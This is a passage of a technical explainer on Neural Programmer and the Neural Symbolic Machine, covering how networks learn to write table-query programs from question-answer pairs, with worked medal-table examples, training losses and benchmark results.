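# Neural Programmer and Neural Symbolic Machines: answering questions about tables by learning to write programs

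## What does it mean to answer a question about a table by running a program?

Neural Programmer and Neural Symbolic Machines are neural networks that answer a question about a table or database by producing a short program, which ordinary software then runs to get the answer. Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever published *Neural Programmer* in 2015, and Chen Liang, Jonathan Berant and colleagues followed with the Neural Symbolic Machine in 2016. Both networks learn from questions and their answers, without being shown the correct programs.

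The work belongs to semantic parsing, the task of translating ordinary sentences into programs a computer can run. Papers in the field often call these programs logical forms. Here, a program is a short sequence of operations on a table, such as filter, count or argmax (pick the row with the highest value in some column). An interpreter runs the program and returns its result. People write the interpreter's code in advance, and training does not change it.

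### A medal table and three questions

*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the task with a medal table of seven nations. The first four rows are enough for most purposes.

| Nation | Rank | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| GBR | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| CHN | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| RUS | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The third question below comes from Agarwal and colleagues; the other two need slightly different operations.

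| | Question | Program | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | How many nations won more than 5 silver medals? | filter(Silver > 5), count | 2 |
| Q2 | Which nation with fewer than 10 golds won the most silvers? | filter(Gold < 10), argmax(Silver), read Nation | CHN |
| Q3 | Which nation won the most silver medals? | argmax(Silver), read Nation | USA |

For Q1, the interpreter starts with all four rows, keeps the two whose Silver value is above 5 (USA with 12, CHN with 11) and counts them. For Q2, it drops the USA, since 10 is not fewer than 10, then compares the Silver values of the three remaining nations and returns CHN. The order of the steps matters, because if argmax came first it would pick the USA, and the filter would then remove that row and leave nothing. So any model that writes multi-step programs needs a way to pass intermediate results from one step to the next, and the two networks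 do this quite differently.

A program records how to get an answer, so it can still be right after the table changes. If the table gains a fifth nation with 6 silvers, the stored answer to Q1 becomes wrong, but running the program again returns the correct answer, 3. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) make the same point about large databases whose facts change in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*. Using a program also separates understanding the question, which the semantic parser does, from computing the answer, which the interpreter does. Liang (2016) illustrates this separation in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* with the example that a person can understand a question about the largest prime below 10 without working out that the answer is 7.

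The alternative is end-to-end neural answering, in which the network takes the question and the table and outputs "2" with no program in between. Percy Liang of Stanford (not Chen Liang) judged in 2016 that such networks were simpler to build but needed more data, and thought it unclear whether they could learn complex logical reasoning that carries over to new cases.

Papers usually evaluate either approach by answer accuracy (also called denotation accuracy or execution accuracy), the share of questions whose final answer is right. This measure ignores how the program reached the answer. On Q3, a program that picks the nation with the most golds also returns USA, so it counts as correct even though its steps are wrong. Program accuracy, the share of questions for which every step of the program is right, is stricter but much harder to measure, because someone has to know the right steps.

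### How a network can write a program at all

A network chooses among operations by giving each a score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. In Liang's worked example, two candidates with scores of +1 and −1 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Most systems of the period generated sequences with a recurrent encoder-decoder. The encoder reads the question one word at a time, updating a list of numbers after each word. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using a softmax to assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and each chosen token becomes an input to the next step. The probability of the full program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so five tokens at 0.9 each give a program with probability of about 0.59.

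Training uses gradient descent. This procedure calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would change the error on the training examples, shifts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

### Semantic parsing before neural networks

Programs that answer questions are much older than Neural Programmer and Neural Symbolic Machines. In the 1960s and 1970s, LUNAR answered questions about a database of moon rocks, and SHRDLU took instructions, some quite intricate, about toy blocks. Both relied on handwritten rules, and Liang describes how hard it became to extend such rules beyond their narrow domains.

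In the 1990s researchers began training systems to translate questions into programs, using examples that paired each question with its correct program. This is now called full supervision. For Q2, the learner would get the question, the table and the three-step program. People still wrote a grammar by hand, which is a set of rules linking phrases to pieces of program. The grammar supplied the candidate programs, and the learned part ranked them. Liang's toy grammar has one rule that turns "largest" into a maximum and another that wrongly turns it into a minimum. Training lowers the wrong rule's weight, so nobody needs to delete it.

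Around 2010, several groups dropped the programs from the training data. Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues (2010), in *Driving Semantic Parsing from World's Response*, trained a parser using only a yes-or-no signal, and Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011), in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, used questions and their answers. This is called weak supervision. For Q2, the learner gets the question, the table and "CHN", and has to find a program that produces that answer.

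Liang's survey sets out how a parser can learn from so little. For each training question the grammar proposes candidate programs and the interpreter runs them. The training objective is then

log Σ p(z | question, table), with the sum over every candidate program z that returns the known answer.

Raising this quantity moves probability from candidate programs that return a wrong answer to those that return the right one. Suppose four candidates have probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the middle two return the right answer. The update pulls the model towards 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The two matching programs share all the probability in proportion to what they already had, so the more probable one stays more probable, even if it matched by luck.

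The other difficulty is that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, so the parser cannot run them all. Instead, it uses beam search, which builds programs piece by piece and keeps only the most probable partial ones, typically 200 in the systems Liang surveys. This discards any correct program whose first half looks improbable, so that program receives no credit.

### Why not just write the programs down?

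The argument for weak supervision is that answers are easier to annotate than programs. Anyone who can read a medal table can write "CHN" next to Q2. Liang, Jordan and Klein point out that an annotator must be proficient in a formal language to write the program, which drastically shrinks the pool of annotators. Clarke and colleagues called the need for annotated programs "a major bottleneck".

Later measurements give a more mixed picture. For *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had two experts write queries in SQL, the standard database language, for 14,149 questions about Wikipedia tables. The experts succeeded on 11,468 of them, averaging 33.9 seconds per query. That comes to roughly 108 hours of expert time, which is substantial but not prohibitive. But checking the queries was harder. In a pilot, the two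 experts accepted each other's queries only 70.4% of the time before discussion and 94.5% after it.

Yih and colleagues go further and dispute that programs take more work to collect than answers. They built an interface that let an expert assemble a program by picking from menus, and timed one expert on 50 questions about Freebase, a large public database of facts. The expert took 21 seconds per question to build a program and 82 seconds to look up the answers. Most of the questions were simple, and some had long lists of answers that are tedious to copy out, so the result probably does not carry over to questions like Q2. Training on programs also worked better, with the same parser getting 63.9% of questions exactly right when it learned from programs and 58.8% when it learned from answers.

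That contradicts the result of Liang, Jordan and Klein, whose parser learned from answers and beat rivals trained on annotated programs on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography. Yih and colleagues suspect that the size of the database explains the difference. In a small database, few programs produce the right answer, so the answer nearly determines the program. Many programs can produce it in Freebase, and an annotated program rules out most of them.

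Hard questions remain difficult to annotate, even for careful teams. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two current benchmarks that pair questions with SQL queries. They found faults in 52.8% of 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. Some of these faults are ambiguous questions rather than wrong queries. Others are plain mistakes, such as using a column of enrolments from kindergarten up to answer a question about grades 1 to 12. The BIRD examples had these faults despite double-blind annotation and an expert review. The cost of annotation is therefore still a reason to use weak supervision, though that cost comes more from expertise and checking than from the hours spent typing queries.

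### WikiTableQuestions and the parser to beat

Few older datasets had questions that were both complicated and varied in topic. GeoQuery has nested questions about one small domain, while WebQuestions, the source of Yih and colleagues' questions, covers many topics, but most of its questions ask for a single fact. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, built WikiTableQuestions to combine complexity with variety, and much of the later work uses it as a benchmark.

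Pasupat and Liang built the WikiTableQuestions dataset from Wikipedia tables with at least 8 rows and 5 columns. They paid crowd workers to write questions about the tables, using prompts such as one asking for a question that requires calculation. Other workers then answered the questions, and Pasupat and Liang kept the roughly 69% on which at least two workers agreed. The dataset has 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables, and each question comes with an answer but no program.

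Pasupat and Liang kept a fifth of the tables for testing, so a system is tested on column names that it never saw in training. Pasupat (2016), in *WikiTableQuestions*, gives an example from a runner's results. To find the city of the runner's last first-place finish, a system has to connect "place" with a column headed Position and "city" with one headed Venue. Some questions also require common sense, since placing "5th or better" means a position of 5 or less, but scoring "5 or better" means 5 or more.

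*Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) reports the customary split as 11,321 questions for training, 2,831 for development and 4,344 for testing, or 18,496 in total. The remaining 3,537 are in a separate file that the original experiments left out, according to Pasupat and Liang's page for the dataset.

Pasupat and Liang's own parser shows what a grammar could do here. It works in four steps.

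1. It converts the table into a graph, with a node for each row and each cell entry and a labelled edge for each column. Extra edges record that "1900" might be a number or a date, and which row comes next.
2. It builds candidate programs from a grammar. Names and numbers in a program must come from words in the question, but columns and operations may appear with no matching word at all. For Q2 the parser would have to find the 10 in the question, and could bring in Gold, Silver and argmax freely. Beam search keeps the best 200 partial programs of each kind and size, and pruning removes those that make no sense or return nothing.
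3. It scores each candidate on features that link phrases to operations, such as "last" occurring together with argmax, and turns the scores into probabilities.
4. It runs the most probable program and returns the result.

On the test tables, the parser answered 37.1% of questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for a system that simply picked a likely cell and 24.3% for a parser limited to looking things up and counting. For 76.6% of the test questions, at least one of the parser's candidate programs returned the right answer. Some of those programs were wrong and returned it by luck, so this figure overstates how often the parser failed only because it chose the wrong candidate. When Pasupat and Liang wrote correct programs by hand for a sample of 200 questions, the parser had the correct program among its candidates for only 53.5% of them.

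Programs also can't answer every question in the dataset. Pasupat and Liang sorted a sample of 200 questions by hand and found that no program from their grammar could handle 21% of them. Some were yes-or-no questions, some depended on words like "consecutive", some concerned cells containing several items, and a few had wrong answers in the data. Neelakantan and colleagues later called this 21% "not answerable", which overstates it, since crowd workers had answered them. Other program languages covered about the same share of questions. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016) reports correct programs for 84% of 300 training questions, and Shi and colleagues' experts could express 81.1% of their questions in SQL.

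Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever wanted to get rid of the grammar as well as the annotated programs, so that the designer would supply only a list of basic operations. This makes training difficult, because gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly, and there is nothing halfway between choosing count and choosing argmax. Neural Programmer gets around this by blending all the options during training. The Neural Symbolic Machine commits to one option at a time, so it has to search for programs that work and store the ones it finds, which Neural Programmer does not need to do. In both systems, an interpreter counts and compares exactly, whether a table has four rows or four thousand, but it can carry out only the operations built into it. Roughly a fifth of the questions in WikiTableQuestions have fallen outside every list of operations that people have tried.

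## How does Neural Programmer learn programs by gradient descent?

Neural Programmer answers a question in four steps. At each step it assigns a probability to every operation on its list and to every column of the table. It then runs all the operations on all the columns and adds up the results, weighted by their probabilities, which is called soft selection. A small change in any probability therefore makes a small change in the answer, as gradient descent requires. After training, the network uses only the most probable operation and column at each step. This hard selection turns the four steps into an ordinary program.

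Neural Programmer (Neelakantan et al., 2015) is a network with four parts. A question network turns the question into a list of numbers, a selector produces the probabilities, a set of fixed operations does the arithmetic, and a history network records the selector's earlier choices. Gradient descent adjusts everything except the operations. The designer sets the number of steps, T, in advance, and the 2015 experiments all used T = 4. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) describes a different system with a similar name, which learns tasks such as addition and sorting from execution traces, examples that show every step of the correct program.

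### How the network chooses an operation and a column

The question network is a recurrent encoder. Each word wᵢ has a vector V(wᵢ), a list of 256 numbers that training adjusts, which updates the encoder's state z:

zᵢ = tanh(W_question [zᵢ₋₁; V(wᵢ)])

The square brackets join two lists end to end, W_question is a matrix of adjustable weights, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The state after the last word, q, represents the whole question. For tables with five columns, Neelakantan and colleagues used a network that processed the question in both directions, because a one-way network retained information poorly from the start of a long question. For ten columns, they also gave the network access to individual words at every step.

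Before the network reads the question, a preprocessing step removes the numbers and stores each one in a list with the word to its left. In Q1 ("How many nations won more than 5 silver medals?"), it stores 5 with the word "than".

The selector then computes two sets of probabilities at step t:

opₜ = softmax(U tanh(W_op [q; hₜ]))

colₜ = softmax(P tanh(W_col [q; hₜ]))

U holds one vector for each operation, and P holds one for each column name. The tanh term combines the question q and the history hₜ into a single vector. Multiplying that vector by U gives each operation a score, which is high when the operation's vector points in the same direction as the combined vector. Columns are scored in the same way using P. Their vectors come from the words in their names, so the same weights can handle a table with three columns or ten.

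The history network supplies hₜ. It takes the operation and column vectors from the previous step, averages them according to the probabilities they had, and mixes the result into its own state:

hₜ = tanh(W_history [opₜ₋₁U; colₜ₋₁P; hₜ₋₁])

The question vector q is the same at every step. Without hₜ, the selector would produce the same probabilities at all four steps, and the network could never select the greater operation at one step and count at the next.

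### Nine operations and three variables

The operations pass information to each other through three variables. The row selector holds a number from 0 to 1 for each row, which measures how far the row is currently selected and starts at 1. The scalar answer is a single number, used for questions like Q1. The lookup answer holds the probability that each cell belongs to the answer.

| Operation | What it computes at step t | Variable it changes |
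|---|---|---|
| sum | total of each column, with each cell multiplied by its row's selector value | scalar answer |
| count | total of the row selector | scalar answer |
| difference | scalar answer at step t−3 minus scalar answer at step t−1 | scalar answer |
| greater | 1 for each cell above the pivot number, otherwise 0 | row selector |
| lesser | 1 for each cell below the pivot number, otherwise 0 | row selector |
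| and | for each row, the smaller of its last two selector values | row selector |
| or | for each row, the larger of its last two selector values | row selector |
| assign | the row selector, copied onto a column to mark cells as the answer | lookup answer |
| reset | 1 for every row | row selector |

This list has no argmax, so the 2015 network could not answer Q2 or Q3, which ask for the nation with the most silvers. Neelakantan and colleagues note that operations such as max, min and equal-to would be easy to add.

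Soft selection applies when the results go into the variables. Write opₜ(count) for the probability of count at step t and colₜ(j) for the probability of column j. Then

rowₜ[i] = opₜ(and) andₜ[i] + opₜ(or) orₜ[i] + opₜ(reset) + Σⱼ colₜ(j) (opₜ(greater) greater[i][j] + opₜ(lesser) lesser[i][j])

scalarₜ = opₜ(count) countₜ + opₜ(difference) differenceₜ + Σⱼ colₜ(j) opₜ(sum) sumₜ[j]

lookupₜ[i][j] = colₜ(j) opₜ(assign) rowₜ₋₁[i]

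Greater and lesser compare the table with a pivot number taken from the question. When a question contains several numbers, the network blends them too. It multiplies the vector for the operation, U(greater) say, by the question network's state at the word just left of each number, and a softmax turns the results into weights β:

pivot = Σₖ β(k) × (k-th number in the question)

Q1 contains one number, so its weight is 1 and the pivot is exactly 5.

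Each comparison applies to the whole table, including rows that an earlier step has ruled out. A second comparison therefore overwrites the first, and the network needs the `and` operation to combine them. One test question asks for the sum of column H over rows where column C is above 50.32 and column E is below 20.21. The trained network answered it by applying `greater` to C and `lesser` to E, combining the results with `and`, then applying `sum` to H, which used all four available steps. A question with three conditions would need six steps.

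### What reset is for

Many questions need fewer than four steps, and reset fills the spare ones. The answer comes only from the last step, so the program for Q1 has to end with count at step 4. The full program is reset, reset, greater on Silver, count.

In longer programs, reset is also used to select all the rows again after a step that clears the selection. When a step picks sum, count, difference or assign, nothing goes into the row selector, so under hard selection every row drops to 0. For a question that asks for the difference between the sum of column A and the number of rows, the trained network produced sum on A, reset, count, difference. The reset selects all the rows again, so count returns the right number instead of adding up a column of zeros. Difference then subtracts the result of step 3 from the result of step 1. This is why difference is defined to use the result from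 three steps back, which is rather rigid because both numbers have to be produced at exactly the right steps.

Reset can't fill an unused step in the middle of a program, because it discards any earlier filtering. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a skip token. It trains a network that learns its own operations from examples and, like Neural Programmer, makes a soft choice among them. The skip token keeps the previous result in proportion to the probability of skipping. A skip can therefore go anywhere in the program without erasing earlier results.

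### Working Q1 by hand

Suppose a partly trained network is given Q1 and the medal table. At steps 1 and 2, it assigns probability 1 to reset. At step 3, it assigns probability 0.8 to greater and 0.2 to reset, and for the columns, 0.9 to Silver and 0.1 to Gold. At step 4, it assigns probability 1 to count.

At step 3, each row gets 0.2 from reset, regardless of its medal counts. It also gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it has more than 5 silvers, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if it has more than 5 golds.

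| Nation | Silver | Gold | From reset | From greater on Silver | From greater on Gold | Row selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 12 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| GBR | 4 | 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| CHN | 11 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| RUS | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

At step 4, count adds up the last column and gets 2.48. The right answer is 2, so this is 0.48 too high. For an error this small, the loss is half the square of the error, 0.5 × 0.48² = 0.115.

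To see what the gradient does, let p be the probability of greater and s the probability of Silver. Reset keeps four rows, greater on Silver keeps two and greater on Gold keeps three, so

count = 4(1 − p) + p(2s + 3(1 − s)) = 4 − p(1 + s)

With p = 0.8 and s = 0.9, this gives 2.48 again. Raising p by 0.01 lowers the count by 0.019, and raising s by 0.01 lowers it by 0.008. The count is too high, so both changes reduce the loss. Multiplying the count's rates of change, −1.9 for p and −0.8 for s, by the error of 0.48 gives the gradients of the loss, −0.912 for p and −0.384 for s.

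Training changes these probabilities through the scores behind them. For a choice between two options, the probability changes with its own score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for greater and 0.09 for Silver. So the gradient is −0.146 for the score of greater, +0.146 for reset, −0.035 for Silver and +0.035 for Gold. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, which shifts probability from reset to greater and from Gold to Silver. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the scores, greater would rise from 0.8 to 0.843 and Silver from 0.9 to 0.906. The count would fall to 2.39 and the loss to 0.078. In the real network, gradient descent updates the weight matrices and word vectors that produce the scores, so each step also affects other questions with similar wording.

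The answer alone was enough to produce this correction, but it is a fairly crude signal. Suppose that step 4 had given count a probability of 0.9 and reset 0.1. The answer would have been 0.9 × 2.48 = 2.23, which is closer to 2 but still too high, so the gradient would have lowered the probability of count, even though count is correct. When an answer is too high, the gradient lowers the probability of every choice that raised it. Training works only because other questions, with other tables and answers, push in the right direction often enough to cancel such mistakes.

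The pivot gets an even weaker signal. Suppose a question contains the numbers 5 and 10, and the *greater* operation weights them 0.7 and 0.3, giving a pivot of 6.5. Moving the pivot to 6.4 changes none of the comparisons in the medal table, because no cell lies between the two values, so the gradient is zero. Sheneman (2026) makes the general point in *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* that gradient descent cannot learn a parameter that feeds only into a comparison. Under the 2015 formulas, the weights β can improve only indirectly, because they depend on vectors that are also used by the selector and trained through it. That was probably enough because the synthetic questions made it easy to match numbers to operations. In "greater 50.32 C", for example, the word to the left of the number is the name of the operation.

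### Two losses for two kinds of answer

Half the squared error is only part of the loss for numbers. With a = |scalar answer − true answer|, the Huber loss is

½a² if a ≤ δ, and δa − ½δ² if a > δ

where δ is a constant that the designer sets. Neelakantan and colleagues tried 10, 25 and 50. Large errors are common early on, since a sum over a hundred rows can easily miss by several hundred. An error of 400 would cost 80,000 under the squared loss, and with δ = 10 it costs 3,950. The gradient with respect to the answer also stops growing at δ. In their experiments the squared loss made training unstable, while the absolute error made it difficult near zero, where its slope jumps.

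When the answer consists of cells from the table, the network uses a log-loss over all M rows and C columns:

−(1/MC) Σ [y log(lookup) + (1 − y) log(1 − lookup)]

Here y is 1 for a cell in the answer and 0 for any other cell. A correct cell with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.105 to the sum, and a wrong cell with a probability of 0.28 contributes 0.329. The loss is an average over every cell, which tends to make it small next to the Huber loss, so a factor λ scales it up. Neelakantan and colleagues searched values of λ from 25 to 100. They found that end-to-end training still required retuning both λ and δ for each random starting point.

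### From a blend to a single program

After training, the network selects operations, columns and pivots each with a plain maximum instead of a softmax. In the worked example, it selects greater over reset and Silver over Gold, so the row selector becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and count returns exactly 2.

Hard selection matters more for longer tables, because the error from blending operations can grow with the number of rows. Suppose that 50 of 100 rows meet a condition, and the network puts 98% probability on *greater* and 2% on *reset*, which selects every row. The blended count is 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 100 = 51, while hard selection returns the correct count of 50. Avoiding this error also lets the network handle tables longer than any in its training data.

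But a blend of choices can give the right answer even when none of them would alone. Suppose the answer to "How many nations won more than 5 gold medals?" is 3, and the network wrongly puts all its column weight on Silver and splits its operation weight evenly between greater and reset. The row selector is then 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, which adds up to 3. The loss is zero, so training on this example doesn't correct the mistake. Hard selection would return 2 if it picked greater and 4 if it picked reset.

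Researchers now study this problem mostly in logic gate networks, where training uses the same softmax mixture to choose one of 16 logic gates for each unit. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report that switching from mixtures to single gates can lower accuracy by 3%. They cut that gap by 98% by adding random noise to the scores and using a single gate to compute the output, while still computing gradients from the mixture. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that even when a network's mixtures perform as well as possible and each puts nearly all its probability on one gate, taking the most probable gates can give a result worse than the best single-gate network by a fixed amount.

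Gerlach's proof relies on networks with more and more gates, while Neural Programmer makes two choices at each of four steps and picks a couple of pivots, so small uncertainties can add up far less. The 2015 accuracy figures were also measured with hard selection, so they already include any loss from the switch from soft selection. Since those accuracies are around 99%, the loss on those questions must have been small. Macfarlane and colleagues avoid the switch. At test time their network makes a first guess at a program, improves it by gradient descent on the examples given, and then runs the softened version. This keeps training and use consistent, but the final program is a blend rather than a list of definite operations.

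### Noise in the gradient

Differentiable choices didn't make training easy. Neelakantan and colleagues found it difficult, and the fix that helped most was to add random noise to the gradient at every training step. The noise comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance

(training step)^−0.55

The variance of the noise added to the gradient starts at 1 and falls to about 0.022 by step 1,000 and about 0.002 by step 100,000. The four main weight matrices hold about 590,000 numbers, so the initial noise on them forms a vector with a length of about 770. Training also scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold, which was never more than 50. The network therefore moves almost at random in the first steps, and the gradient mostly determines its direction once the noise fades. Neelakantan and colleagues say the noise lets the model explore more programs.

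Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, measured how much the noise helps. On questions about a single column of numbers, they trained Neural Programmer with 72 combinations of settings and three random starting points each, making 216 runs. Without noise, 1 run reached 100% test accuracy. With noise, 9 did, and they covered all three starting points. No run with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reached 100%.

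They also compared the best settings on two harder tasks.

| Task | Neither | Noise | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables with five columns | 95.3% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Tables with text entries | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 97.3% |

On five columns, noise alone cut the error rate from 4.7% to 1.3%. The benefit is less clear for text entries, where dropout alone did better and adding noise to dropout worsened the results. The 216 runs are probably more telling, because they show how often training fails. Even with noise, only about 4% of the runs completely solved the simplest version of the task.

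Noise still helps some networks, though recent work tends to add it to the weights. In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026) found that weight noise cut the error of a small image classifier from 69.9% to 62.4%, but helped by at most about a tenth of a percentage point on two text classification tasks. They suggest that the loss on the text tasks was smooth enough for ordinary gradient descent to work without noise. If so, the large effect of noise on Neural Programmer fits with its loss being rough, with many poor solutions where training can get stuck.

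*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) provides further evidence of that roughness. It compared gradient descent with older search methods on twelve small programming tasks, such as subtracting 1 from a binary number, each with up to 16 input–output examples. The gradient method blended options much as Neural Programmer does, and a tuned version also used gradient noise. It found a correct program on six of the twelve tasks, often in a small fraction of its runs. Sketch, a program-writing tool that treats the examples as constraints to satisfy, solved all twelve.

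Gaunt and colleagues also built a task to show where gradient descent gets stuck. The learner has to recover a string of bits using only information about neighbouring pairs, and the number of points where it can get stuck grows exponentially with the length of the string. Without tuning, gradient descent succeeded in every run for 4 bits, in 14% of runs for 16 bits and in none for 32 bits.

A constraint solver would not necessarily have beaten Neural Programmer, because Gaunt and colleagues looked for one program at a time and had no English to interpret, whereas Neural Programmer has to learn what words mean from thousands of questions at once. The variety of questions probably helps it, because a blend that happens to fit one question is unlikely to fit the rest. Still, their results suggest that gradient descent would work less well on longer programs, and Neural Programmer's programs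 have at most four steps. Sheneman's system avoids this difficulty by having a language model propose the structure of a program and using gradient descent only to adjust the numbers inside it.

### Results on synthetic questions

Neelakantan and colleagues tested the network on questions and tables that they generated automatically, partly because the largest real dataset they knew of had about 14,000 training examples. They trained it on 50,000 triples of a question, a table and an answer. The training tables had 30 to 100 rows of random numbers between −100 and 100. The test tables had 120 rows and numbers between −200 and 200, so a network that had overfitted to the size of the training tables would have done badly.

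The questions come from templates such as "greater [number] sum". A single-column table has 23 templates, covering sums, counts, printed lists, one or two conditions, and differences. The number grows quickly with more columns because each part of the question can refer to a different column. Every test question comes from a different template, and many of those templates never appear in training.

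| Test | Test templates | Accuracy | Templates seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 column | 23 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 columns | 307 | 99.02% | 100% |
| 5 columns | 1,231 | 99.11% | 98.62% |
| 10 columns | 7,900 | 99.13% | 62.44% |
| Varied wording, 1 column | 1,368 | 96.49% | 100% |
| Varied wording, 5 columns | 24,000 | 88.99% | 31.31% |
| Text entries, 2 columns | 1,125 | 99.11% | 97.42% |
| Text entries, 5 columns | 14,600 | 98.03% | 31.02% |

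The ten-column result is the best evidence that the network learned to combine operations rather than memorise whole questions. About 38% of the test templates were new. Even if every error fell on a new template, the network would still have answered about 97.7% of the new ones correctly. Plain recurrent networks did much worse on an easier version of the task. However, the new templates only rearranged columns and operations that training had already covered. For example, a new template might ask for a sum over column H with conditions on C and E.

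The model had more trouble when the wording varied. A question could ask for a sum with "sum", "sum of", "total" or "total of", and could express "greater" in six ways. On a single column, accuracy fell from 100% to 96.49%, although all of the templates had appeared in training. On five columns, it fell to 88.99%. These variations are small compared with the ways people phrase questions, and they account for the lowest scores in the table.

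For the tests with text entries, the network had a tenth operation, text match, which selects rows whose text matches a word in the question. It works in two passes. The first pass compares every text cell with the whole question and uses the cells that match best to build a rough summary of each column. The second pass uses that summary and the column's name to find the part of the question about that column, then compares the column's cells with only that part. This lets the network search each column for the right word when a question asks for rows with word:1 in column C and word:7 in column A. The vocabulary in the test had only ten words.

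Almost all the errors in these experiments were on questions that needed the difference operation. Neelakantan and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is that a difference depends on two separate results, which the model must produce at steps 1 and 3 with a reset in between, so a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong.

Neelakantan and colleagues inspected the programs from the single-column test and confirmed that they were correct. The other scores measure only whether the answers were right, but luck is unlikely to account for much of them. Answers had to be correct to one decimal place, and a wrong program would rarely match the sum of 120 random numbers that closely.

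### What the synthetic questions leave untested

That same feature makes the synthetic task easier to learn from than a real table. Coincidences like the one in Q3, where the nation with the most silvers also has the most golds, are rare in long tables of random numbers, so the training signal almost always favors the right program.

The language of the synthetic questions is also far simpler than that of real ones. A synthetic question names columns by letter and operations by a few fixed words, in roughly the same order as the program. The network never had to match "city" to a column headed Venue, as in Pasupat's example, or handle unfamiliar column names, ordering words such as "last", or questions that leave the relevant column unstated.

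In their 2016 follow-up, Neelakantan and colleagues point out that the synthetic data also marked the position of the answer whenever it was a cell in the table. The training loss used different formulas for computed numbers and cells, so training required knowing in advance which kind of answer each question had. Real datasets give the answer only as text. For example, the answer to Q1 is "2", and the medal table contains a 2 in two places, as the rank of GBR and as the number of golds won by RUS. From the answer alone, the network could not tell whether to count rows or look up one of those cells.

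## What had to change for Neural Programmer to work on real tables?

Unlike the synthetic questions, WikiTableQuestions has unfamiliar column names and unmarked answers. It also has less than a quarter as many training questions.

In their 2016 version, Neelakantan and colleagues kept the four steps, soft selection during training, hard selection afterwards, and the row selector that links the steps. They replaced most of the operations, added ways to connect question words with table cells, and rewrote the loss. They also switched the question network to an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps from earlier words. At every step, the selector now also receives a weighted average of the question network's word states, with weights that depend on the steps already taken.

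### Fifteen operations

| Group | Operations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | count | adds up the row selector |
| Superlatives | argmax, argmin | keep the selected row with the highest or lowest value in a column |
| Comparisons | >, <, ≥, ≤ | select rows by comparing a column with a number from the question |
| Matching | select, most frequent entry | select rows whose cell in a column appears in the question, or holds that column's commonest value |
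| Row order | first, last, previous, next | keep the first or last selected row, or move the selection up or down by one row |
| Output | print | marks the selected rows' cells in a column as the answer |
| Reset | reset | selects every row |

Print is the 2015 assign operation under a new name. The new list drops sum, difference, `and` and `or`. Neelakantan and colleagues chose the operations to closely match those of Pasupat and Liang's parser, but that parser could also subtract and combine conditions. Pasupat and Liang found that 20.5% of a sample of 200 questions needed arithmetic, a union or an intersection.

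Losing the arithmetic operations probably did little harm. *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) sorted the calculation questions in WikiTableQuestions by type and found 1,704 that need a count, compared with 105 that need a sum and 103 that need a difference. Almost all the errors on synthetic questions also came from the difference operation.

The `select` operation does part of what `or` did, by marking every cell that appears in the question. For "who had more silver medals, cuba or brazil?", it picks out both rows at once. No operation replaces `and`. Comparisons and `select` both start from the whole table, as comparisons did in 2015, so a second condition overwrites the first. The model therefore can't answer a question such as "How many nations won more than 5 silvers and fewer than 10 golds?"

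### Argmax on partly selected rows

With hard selection, argmax is simple: look at the selected rows and keep the one with the highest value. During training, though, a row can be 0.2 selected, and the operation needs a sensible result for that too. Write r[i] for the row selector's value for row i. For a given column,

argmax[i] = max(0, r[i] − Σₖ r[k]), with the sum over every row k that has a higher value than row i.

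Each row's new selector value is its old one minus the selector values of all the rows that rank above it. In Q2 ("Which nation with fewer than 10 golds won the most silvers?"), suppose the network has put probability 0.8 on "less than" with the Gold column and 0.2 on reset. The USA has 10 golds, so its selector value is only the 0.2 from reset.

| Nation | Silver | Row selector | Total for rows with more silvers | argmax on Silver |
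|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 12 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| GBR | 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| CHN | 11 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| RUS | 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

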